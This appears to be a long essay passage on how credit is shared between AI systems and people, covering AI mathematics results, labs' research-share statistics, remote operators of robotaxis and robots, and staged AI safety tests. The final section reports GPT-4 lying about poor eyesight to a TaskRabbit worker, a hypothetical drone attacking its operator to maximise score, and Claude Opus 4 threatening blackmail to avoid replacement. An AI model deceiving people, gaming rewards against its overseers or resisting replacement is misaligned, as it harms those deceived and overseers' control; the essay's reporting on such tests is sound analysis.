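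Nobody had picked the script from a set of machine-written drafts, because there were none. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, wrote that people were ready to believe AI could do things "even if it can't", since its output had improved so much in the previous year. Anyone who knew the podcast could see what was going on, but most of the people who came across the special did not know it. Viewers could not tell from the jokes how the script had been written, just as readers of the Guardian essay could not tell from the prose how many drafts there had been.

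OpenAI made a mistake at a different step in October 2025. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had "all been open for decades".

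Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to him, that already solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on his site means only that Bloom personally doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Much of the confusion came from the word "found", which can mean either coming up with a proof or looking one up.

Some of the reaction went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model "had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them". But the papers were hard to find. Mathematicians use different vocabulary for the same problem in different decades and fields, and the person who knew the list best had missed all ten papers. GPT-5 found proofs that human mathematicians had already written, so "AI finds lost solutions to ten Erdős problems" would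 have been an accurate headline.

### The unit distance proof

Seven months later an OpenAI model did solve an open Erdős problem. OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, with

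$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that the exponent would always drift back towards 1. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement is tiny, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed improvement at all.

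Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce more pairs of points one unit apart. It then used established results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

OpenAI staff had collected Erdős problems and run the model on them to test its research ability. They had not trained it specifically for mathematics, built it to search through proof strategies or aimed it at this problem. The paper lists OpenAI as its only author, but Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Outside mathematicians also checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining the argument.

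OpenAI described the problem as "solved autonomously by AI", which is accurate for the step from question to proof. People chose the collection of problems, judged the result and worked out its significance. OpenAI announced the problem that its model solved from a larger collection, and that selection matters for judging how good the model is at mathematics generally, though not for whether the theorem is true. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computation and published the results, the kind of information missing from the Belamy sale.

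Some mathematicians thought the model showed limited originality. Its tools were not new, although their use in this area apparently was. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts added that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample. But the number theorist Arul Shankar wrote that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything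 about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes".

By the ordinary standard for crediting mathematicians, the model found the proof. It drew on number theory that people had created, as the Belamy network trained on portraits that painters had made. But human mathematicians also learn from books and build on old theorems, and they still get credit for their results.

### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

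Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every logical step. Agents running its Claude model wrote it in eleven days.

Anthropic reports in the accompanying paper that a small team started the agents in early August. After that, it says, people "occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement" but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the theorem. The agents worked in parallel, writing the intermediate statements, checking one another's wording and proving the statements. The finished work has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs,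 according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University.

Members of that group, with two collaborators, had built Prove2Me, the platform the agents depended on. It arranges the statements in one tree, tracks which theorems rely on which others and keeps a plain-language description of each, so that agents can find and reuse results. Anthropic also noted that the agents' plan closely followed Wiles's original proof.

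Lean did most of the selecting, because it rejected any proof with a gap. Claude wrote about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 460 for each line of the final proof, so most of what it wrote was reasoning, messages and failed attempts. Readers don't need to know how many attempts there were to trust the proof, but they do need to know that the one-line statement means what it should and that the agents added no extra assumptions. Anthropic checked the statement with a program that compared it with Mathlib's, and reported that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

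Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem with almost no human help, though people had built the platform and the library. Saying that Claude proved the theorem wrongly credits it with Wiles's work.

### An algorithm for spanning trees

The people in the next case did more than start the software and wait. Given a list of towns and the price of each road that could be built between them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. One classic method, Prim's algorithm, starts at any town and keeps adding the cheapest road from the connected towns to a new one. It gives the right answer, but it takes extra time to find the cheapest road at each step. Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of roads, as the time needed to read the list does. They already had one that relied on random choices, but after decades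 they still hadn't found one without randomness.

In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, published on 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew attention to their disclosure that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

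"Done by AI" is accurate for the central ideas of this paper, according to three people who had professional reasons to claim more credit for themselves. It isn't accurate for the whole paper, because simplifying a proof is also mathematical work and often lets others use the result.

*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper from the same month on a related problem, credits two Astra models in its acknowledgement with help on "some proofs" and with drafting. The label "AI-assisted" could apply to both papers, but it would hide how much they differ.

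### Checking, credit and a result nobody noticed

By August 2026 such results were arriving in batches. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, mentioned ten more open problems that an internal OpenAI model had solved, one of which a colleague of his had worked on as a student. Checking became a larger part of the work people did. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

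The public account can also leave out something that the machine did. On 24 November OpenAI posted a paper by an internal model on how fast a computer can multiply two matrices (grids of numbers). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reported that the model had also proved, along the way, that any circuit of simple logic gates needs more than a fixed number of gates per item to decide whether all the items in a long list are different. Earlier results of this type had shown only that a fixed number per item was needed, and mathematicians had wanted a better one since the 1970s. Nobody had asked the model for this result, and nobody at OpenAI noticed it until two outside mathematicians read the proof. OpenAI's account therefore understated the model's work because its staff had not read the proof closely enough.

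A small intervention can also be important. Anthropic (2026) published a result by Claude on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and explained that Claude had at first been sceptical of its own finding and had continued after "some encouraging prompts". Whoever typed those prompts contributed no mathematics but decided that the work should continue. Anthropic released the transcripts, so readers can judge the contribution.

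There is not yet a consistent convention for crediting AI. OpenAI signs papers as a company, Anthropic names Claude as an author, and Khanna and his colleagues listed themselves as authors but stated that the main ideas were not theirs. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reported that thousands of mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. There is a good argument for that rule, since an author has to answer for errors and a model can't. But an author list that follows the rule doesn't reliably show who had the ideas, and readers who assume it does will underrate the AI's contribution.

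People also dispute what counts as an AI discovery when it builds on earlier human work. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, raised this question about a case in which OpenAI's agents reached a proposed solution in 88 hours, after years of human research. The 88 hours cover only one step in the pipeline, so the figure can be correct and still mislead readers about how long the solution took.

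### What the companies' percentages measure

A single proof can come with an account of who did what, but a research laboratory carries out thousands of tasks, so AI companies have begun to publish averages.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026 | Tasks, weighted by human working time, in which Claude did most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision |
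| OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks in October 2026 | Tasks that researchers handed to agents, that would take a person two to four hours, and that the agents finished without anybody stepping in |
| OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in August 2026 | Hours for which agents ran, with eight hours to a workday |

The share of Anthropic's research tasks led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26%, which is a large change even if the exact level is uncertain. The figure doesn't mean that Claude had 26% of the ideas, worked unsupervised or made research 26% faster. The ratings also come partly from Claude, which may overrate its own contribution. On the other hand, the figure understates Claude's involvement, because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and so had a part in much of the other 74%, where a person led. "AI leads a quarter of Anthropic's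 research tasks" would be a reasonable headline if the article explained "leads".

The evaluator METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

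OpenAI's 46% comes from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), and the comparable figure for March was 23%. Both figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so a change in what they delegate can change the rate. If agents finished 23 of every 100 tasks in March, and researchers then stopped delegating 50 of the kind that agents always failed, the rate would rise to 23 out of 50, or 46%, without any improvement in the agents. That is an extreme case, but OpenAI's task mix did change, and The Rundown AI noted that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the gain. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same months, and researchers were delegating more ambitious work as the year went on.

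The average also combines very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how OpenAI had measured success earlier that year. An AI classifier judged each session, and OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes such tasks measures what people and agents achieved together.

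Researchers can raise their odds by running several agents at once. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four at their daily peak. If four agents each had an independent 46% chance of completing the same task, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. The researcher would still have to recognise which one had succeeded, and the people OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

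The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays counts only running time, so an agent that spends the night on a bad idea adds as much to it as one that solves a problem. Fortune (2026) treated the figure as a measure of results, reporting that the agents produced over three days' worth of "research output" for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully noted that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times the running time gives 3.1 times the science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown.

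"Done by AI" is accurate for much of the coding and monitoring at these companies, and for a growing number of whole tasks, but not for their research as a whole. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue and whether to release a system, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. AI's role has grown since. In the November interviews, researchers said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

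## People who operate the machine while it runs: shops, cars and robots

In cashierless shops, driverless taxis and humanoid robots, people also work while the machine is running, often from another city or continent, whereas an editor or a mathematician usually starts after a program has finished. Some of these workers do the machine's job, but others label recordings afterwards or respond to occasional requests from its software. News stories tend to describe all of them as hidden humans doing the machine's job.

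### Labelling, advising and controlling

A labeller watches recordings and marks what happens in them, such as which shopper took which bottle. Engineers use the marked clips to train the system and to find its mistakes. This work may improve the machine later, but it doesn't change what the machine did during the recording.

Some driverless vehicles get advice from remote staff but keep control of the driving. In February 2026 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about the staff who support their driverless vehicles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explained that when one of Aurora's trucks meets something like an unusual road closure, its software sends a request to a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania, who suggests what to do. The software follows the suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. The specialist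 cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and if nobody replies, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

A controller is a person who moves the machine directly. Tesla told Senator Ed Markey that its remote staff normally advise its robotaxis or send short commands, but that as a last resort they can drive a car themselves. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10.

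| | Labelling | Advice | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person works | After the event | During it, when the software sends a request | During it |
| Who moves the machine | The software | The software | The person |
| What happens if the connection fails | Nothing changes that day | The machine carries on or stops somewhere safe | The machine has to stop or take over |
| Example | Amazon's video annotators | Aurora's truck specialists | Tesla's last-resort driving |

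Delay matters far more for control than for advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car at 35 miles an hour travels 4.7 metres, and a car at Tesla's 10-mile-an-hour limit travels 1.3. Someone suggesting a route round a parked van can respond more slowly, provided that the software is still detecting cyclists. According to the report, no research has established what delay makes advice dangerous.

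California's 2026 regulations also separate the two jobs. According to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules set training standards for both "remote drivers" and "remote assistants" but require a special permit only for drivers. The state originally proposed requiring a permit for both.

### Two ways to measure the help

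The intervention rate is the share of cases in which a person steps in. The operator ratio is the number of machines per person on duty to help them.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Some of those cars are parked or charging. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, which at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour means about 1,200 cars are moving at a typical moment, or 17 per agent. Seventy people cannot steer 1,200 cars, so the story that a call centre secretly drives the fleet cannot be true.

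Very little can be inferred about the intervention rate from the numbers of Waymo's agents and rides. Seventy agents working around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts only seconds. If it lasts thirty, the agents could handle three or four exchanges on every ride, or they could handle one in a hundred rides and be idle the rest of the time.

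Waymo reported 21 "disengagements", in which its self-driving system was switched off, over more than 600,000 miles in 2020, or fewer than one per 28,000 miles. In its letter to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compared this with a former Waymo remote operator's account, reported by Reuters, of disengaging the system and stepping in about 30 times a day. That daily number is higher than the company's total for the year. Markey's office could not explain the gap. The official count may have covered only some kinds of intervention.

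A rate can vary widely depending on what a company counts. Suppose 1,000 taxi rides produce 300 requests for help. The software resolves 250 of them before anybody answers, people answer the other 50, and 10 of those answers change the car's route. The company could truthfully report a rate of 30%, 5% or 1%.

Markey asked how often vehicles request help and what share of those requests changed a vehicle's plans. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, though it wrote that requests per mile had fallen and that its software resolves the "vast majority" before an agent replies. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objected that companies have no common way of counting, so the numbers could mislead. That objection is fair for a bare percentage, but a company could publish all three rates and define each one.

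### Amazon's Just Walk Out

In a Just Walk Out shop, cameras and sensors track what each customer takes, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In April 2024 Amazon announced it was removing the system from 28 Amazon Fresh and two Whole Foods shops in the United States. Many reports then focused on the staff behind it. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* summarises figures that the news site The Information had published. In mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. More than 1,000 remote employees labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system failed.

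On those figures, people reviewed up to 70% of sales, at least 14 times the target. Quartz put the shops first in an article about "humans in disguise" and compared them with the Mechanical Turk. But the chess player inside the Turk chose every move during the game, whereas Amazon said its staff did not watch shoppers live. *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* quotes the company as saying that staff label footage and software produces the receipts.

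Amazon's executives gave differing accounts. Jon Jenkins, who ran the technology, told Axios in *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) that the team numbered "way less than 1,000" and helped in a small percentage of cases. Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out* reports his stronger view that claims of heavy human involvement had "no factual basis".

Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, conceded more in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. He said staff did two jobs. They labelled recordings so that the software could learn, and did this for "a significant portion" of visits when Amazon was opening its larger shops. They also checked some visits before Amazon sent the receipt. The software scores its confidence about who took what, and a person may look at the video when the score is low. Kumar said people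 checked a small share of receipts but wouldn't give a figure. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high and was "probably a combination" of the two jobs.

If he is right, we can infer little from the 700 about how much the software could do alone. Staff might have labelled 660 visits afterwards and checked 40 receipts, in which case the software produced 96% of the bills unaided. Or they might have checked several hundred receipts, and the shops would have depended heavily on people to work out what customers owed. Amazon could resolve this by publishing the share of receipts that staff checked in 2022.

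Some information about the staff was public. Del Rey had reported on people working behind the scenes before the first Amazon Go shop opened to the public, and a spokesperson had confirmed to The Information that human moderators were involved without saying how many, according to Ohio State University's *How does Just Walk Out know what I'm buying?*. But Entrepreneur found that an Amazon post from the previous September credited computer vision, sensors and AI without mentioning human review. Amazon's marketing therefore overstated the system's autonomy, while reports of people in India watching shoppers live understated it.

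### Waymo's agents and the Senate hearing

On 4 February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified to the Senate's commerce committee. In his *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) described nearly 200 million "fully autonomous" miles "without a human behind the wheel". He listed mechanics, technicians and dispatchers among the people who support the cars, but did not mention the remote agents. When Senator Markey questioned him, he acknowledged that some of these agents work in the Philippines. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said (SFist, 2026).

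Some outlets reported the opposite. TechSpot ran the headline "Waymo Admits That Its Autopilot Is Often Just Guys from the Philippines", and its article described cars "switching control" to remote drivers. TechSpot withdrew those words on 10 February, and the correction appears in *Remote drivers intervene in unusual situations* (2026). The Verge had already published *No, remote operators in the Philippines are not ‘controlling’ Waymo robotaxis* (2026), by a journalist who had watched the whole two-hour hearing.

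Waymo's letter to Markey, dated 17 February, gives the fullest account of the job. About half the agents work in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. They answer requests from a shared pool rather than watching particular cars. When the software sends a request, one agent replies and returns to the pool, while the car keeps driving and can reject the reply. Some requests are simple checks of whether a car is clean or still has somebody in it, and others are for a route round an obstacle. The questions are often multiple choice, according to a company statement quoted by The Autopian. A specialised team in the United States deals with collisions and the police, and has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

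A human agent's advice can still decide what a car does. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

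Every company in Markey's inquiry said its software would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when a suggested route would hit a cyclist the sensors can detect, but much less plausible when the software has asked for a fact it can't establish itself. In terms of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, the software in Austin gathered the images, the agent interpreted them, and the software decided to go and drove the car.

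Markey also asked in his report whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the case is not evidence against the overseas staff. The investigators have not said why the answer was wrong.

Before the Austin details came out, Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that such agents are drivers "in a very real sense". He has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. Peña had told the senators that the car is "always in charge" of driving, and Koopman pointed out that a person can still do part of a task that something else is in charge of. An agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing some of the driving. He suggested that a Waymo drops for a few tens of seconds from Level 4, where the system needs no human within set areas and conditions, to Level 2,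 where a person has to supervise it constantly.

The Austin case supports Koopman's point about shared work, but Level 2 is a poor description of what Waymo's agents do. A Level 2 driver watches the road throughout and takes the wheel when something goes wrong, and the agents do neither. Koopman accepts that they are not full remote drivers. He thinks the useful question is whether the car and its agents are acceptably safe together, and answering it would require the intervention figures that Waymo has withheld.

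### Robots with an operator out of sight

Humanoid robots often depend on direct human control. At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, Optimus robots walked among the guests, served drinks and chatted. People elsewhere operated them for much of the evening. In one guest's video, a robot's voice acknowledged that a human was assisting it. Guests who didn't ask could easily have thought the robots were holding the conversations themselves.

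The robotics company 1X told customers about its human operators from the start. When it opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it offered an "expert mode" for chores the robot had not learned. The owner books a session, and a 1X employee controls the robot remotely to do the chore, which also gives the company training data. Owners therefore know when a person is in control, but they have to accept that an employee can see into their home through the robot's cameras.

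The number of machines per operator distinguishes these robots from Waymo's cars more clearly than the word "remote" does. A person who controls a robot's every movement can operate only one at a time, while Waymo's fleet has 43 vehicles per agent.

Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, based on a researcher's year inside a robotics laboratory, describes demonstrations in which one operator per robot was not enough. In a race between humanoid robots, one team had four engineers around its machine. Two held the frame that would catch it if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control. The project leader presented the result as the robot's achievement, and the camera filmed only the robot. At another event, a speaker asked a robot for a hug and got one, while an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it out of the audience's sight.

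### The 700 engineers of Builder.ai

Journalists can also describe a hidden workforce that did not exist in the form they reported. Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, offered to build apps with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. After the company went bankrupt in 2025, Mousicos (2025) wrote in *AI Chatbot Turns Out to Be 700 Engineers in India* that it had "reportedly" hired 700 engineers to pose as Natasha and do its work. Similar stories ran in Mashable, MSN and India's Business Standard.

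Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, had also repeated the claim, but several former Builder.ai engineers then told him it was false. He published a correction in *The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025) on 12 June, six days after Mousicos's article. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* gives the same account and lists the headlines that had spread the story.

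Mashable's headline claimed that the company's chatbots were really human employees, while MSN's claimed that engineers in India had done coding work that the company marketed as AI-powered. Mashable's claim is hard to believe even without the former staff's accounts, because a person typing 60 words a minute needs five minutes to write a 300-word reply that a language model produces in seconds. MSN's claim doesn't require anyone to impersonate a chatbot. In 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, The Wall Street Journal had reported doubts about how much of its app-building was automated, which may have made the later story easier to believe.

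The former engineers knew the product but had a reason to defend their work. Orosz had no such reason, since he was withdrawing something he had published. Their testimony is good evidence that 700 people did not pretend to be Natasha, but it doesn't show that Natasha built customers' apps without human programmers. A company can exaggerate its AI without having people pose as its chatbot. Regulators call such exaggeration AI washing when it misleads customers or investors.

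### Why companies use remote staff, and why they are hard to see

Engineers have good reasons to keep people involved. To train a shop's software, they need examples of customers reaching across each other or putting things back, and people have to label what happened. Kumar described a cycle in which staff labelled many visits, engineers ran the software on them to see where it failed, and staff then labelled more visits of that kind. He added that a system cannot audit its own output. When a person operates a robot, the computer can record the camera images, the joint positions and the person's next command, and engineers can train a model to predict that command from the images and positions. Without an operator, a robot that can't yet open a bottle produces few examples of how to open one.

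Remote staff can also rescue a stuck vehicle without waiting for somebody to drive out to it, which is Tesla's reason for letting them control its cars directly. Even Markey, in a later letter to the US road safety regulator, called remote assistance an important back-up for safety, but he objected to its lack of oversight.

Labour researchers object mainly to companies keeping the staff out of sight, which none of these reasons requires. Just Tech's researcher watched engineers spend days or weeks repairing robots between demonstrations. One team worked for months to get a robot to take the cap off a bottle, and the result appeared for one second in a promotional video. The engineers thought repairs were too ordinary to mention. The article argues that junior staff do most of this work, that the institution gets the credit, and that funders then pay for more machines instead of the people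 who keep them going. Taylor, writing about "fauxtomation", makes a similar complaint about customers' unpaid typing.

The article overstates its case when it calls the autonomy in headlines "a performance" and "not a real feature". That description fits the robot that gave the hug, but not 1,200 moving cars with 70 agents. Its account of the Waymo hearing relies on the TechSpot article and places the remote operators in the Philippines without mentioning that half work in the United States.

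The companies' replies to Markey support the point about working conditions, because they contain details that passengers would not otherwise learn. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. Tesla's work up to five days in a row, with about seven and a half hours a day at the screen. Waymo hires its overseas agents through contractors, tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months, and immediately suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. It measures agents on correctness and on how quickly they handle each request, so an agent handling a request about a school bus is also under time pressure.

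Other workers never appear on a company's list of operators because they don't label data or advise or control the machine. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a worker at a Waymo depot whose job includes removing faeces from the back seats. A taxi driver would normally clean up a passenger's mess, so that part of the driver's work has moved to the depot.

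## People who write the scene: tests and experiments reported as a machine's own initiative

People who run a safety test create the machine's surroundings, whereas remote operators help a machine already at work on a street or in a shop. The testers invent a company, write its e-mails, give the model a goal, decide which tools it can use and then watch what it does. A news story that reports only the model's actions can make the episode look like the machine's own idea.

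Researchers have practical reasons to invent situations. If they waited for a dangerous one to arise, they might wait years and get their answer too late. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, explained in a 2023 report that how much harm a language model could do depends on its behaviour in the real world, while most benchmarks use short, self-contained problems such as multiple-choice questions. ARC therefore built agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them realistic tasks.

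Some tests measure whether a model can do something, so the testers may help it along. Others measure whether it would do something that nobody has asked for. Neither kind measures how often the thing happens in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often the situation comes up. If people run an agent *N* times, the expected number of incidents is

$$N \times P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{situation})$$

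where the vertical bar means "given". A staged test estimates only the last factor, because the researchers have made sure that the situation arises every time. Suppose a model misbehaves in 96% of staged runs, and the same situation arises once in ten million real sessions. A billion sessions would then produce about 96 incidents, or roughly one in ten million.

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a test by ARC of whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Boing Boing (2023) listed the steps. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. It then claimed to have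 poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

Boing Boing's headline was about GPT-4 hiring subcontractors, and Cox, writing for Vice, called the worker "unwitting" but also named ARC as the tester. "Hired" suggests that GPT-4 thought of TaskRabbit, opened an account and paid. In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the writer of the newsletter thinkingaides asked how a program stuck at a CAPTCHA had paid anybody, and learned from a six-page record of the test, linked from another ARC report, that ARC had supplied the means.

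People also gave GPT-4 hints. Gadget Review's *GPT-4 Lied About Being Blind to Trick a Human Worker* quotes one, which told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but its "Tasker" could, and adds that the testers provided login details. The article is weak evidence by itself because it wrongly describes ARC as part of OpenAI. But Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who analysed ARC's first report at the time, also concluded that people had directed GPT-4 more than OpenAI's description implied.

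On the available evidence, Futurism made the opposite mistake when it reported that the testers had prompted the model to conceal that it was a robot. In the steps that Boing Boing listed, the testers asked the model only to reason out loud, and its answer included the decision to conceal. ARC set the goal and provided the money and the hints, GPT-4 wrote the message and the lie, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

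The test showed that GPT-4 could deceive somebody in a short exchange, but it suggested that the model could not operate alone. OpenAI reported that the early version ARC tested was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help. Later in 2023, ARC found that its four agents could complete only the easiest of its realistic tasks. These findings got much less attention than the lie. A later account, quoted by thinkingaides in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, said that the "most frightening" finding was perhaps that the model could hire a human and then lie about it, and left out the testers' help. Today's agents can use a web browser themselves and would need much less help.

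### The drone that never flew

The second famous story of 2023 involved no machine. That May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. According to PolitiFact, he described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. In his account, the drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so it attacked the operator when given a "no-go". After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

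The society published the anecdote in its report of the summit, and The War Zone ran a story about a drone that had gone "full Terminator" in an Air Force test. On 2 June the society added a notice, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The War Zone added a correction, and PC Gamer changed its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, though the page's web address still contains the old one.

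Simple arithmetic supports Hamilton's claim that the outcome is plausible. Suppose designers train a simulated drone to score as many points as possible. It gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids four of the attacks. The designers later add a 1,000-point penalty for harming the operator.

| What the simulated drone does | Points at first | Points after the penalty |
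|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | −900 |
| Destroys the tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

A program that finds the highest score will ignore the operator's orders under either rule. But for that to happen, the designers would have had to reward destruction, give no points for obedience, let the drone fire at anything and treat silence from the operator as permission. A thought experiment can identify a bad scoring rule, but many readers took this one as evidence of what a system had done, which a thought experiment can't provide.

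### The blackmail tests of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic published the system card for its Claude 4 models, which reports the models' tests and known risks. It describes a real experiment that used a scenario Anthropic had written. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes the passage that became famous. The testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to e-mails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

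The testers had deliberately left Claude Opus 4 only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The system card reported that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as writing to the decision-makers.

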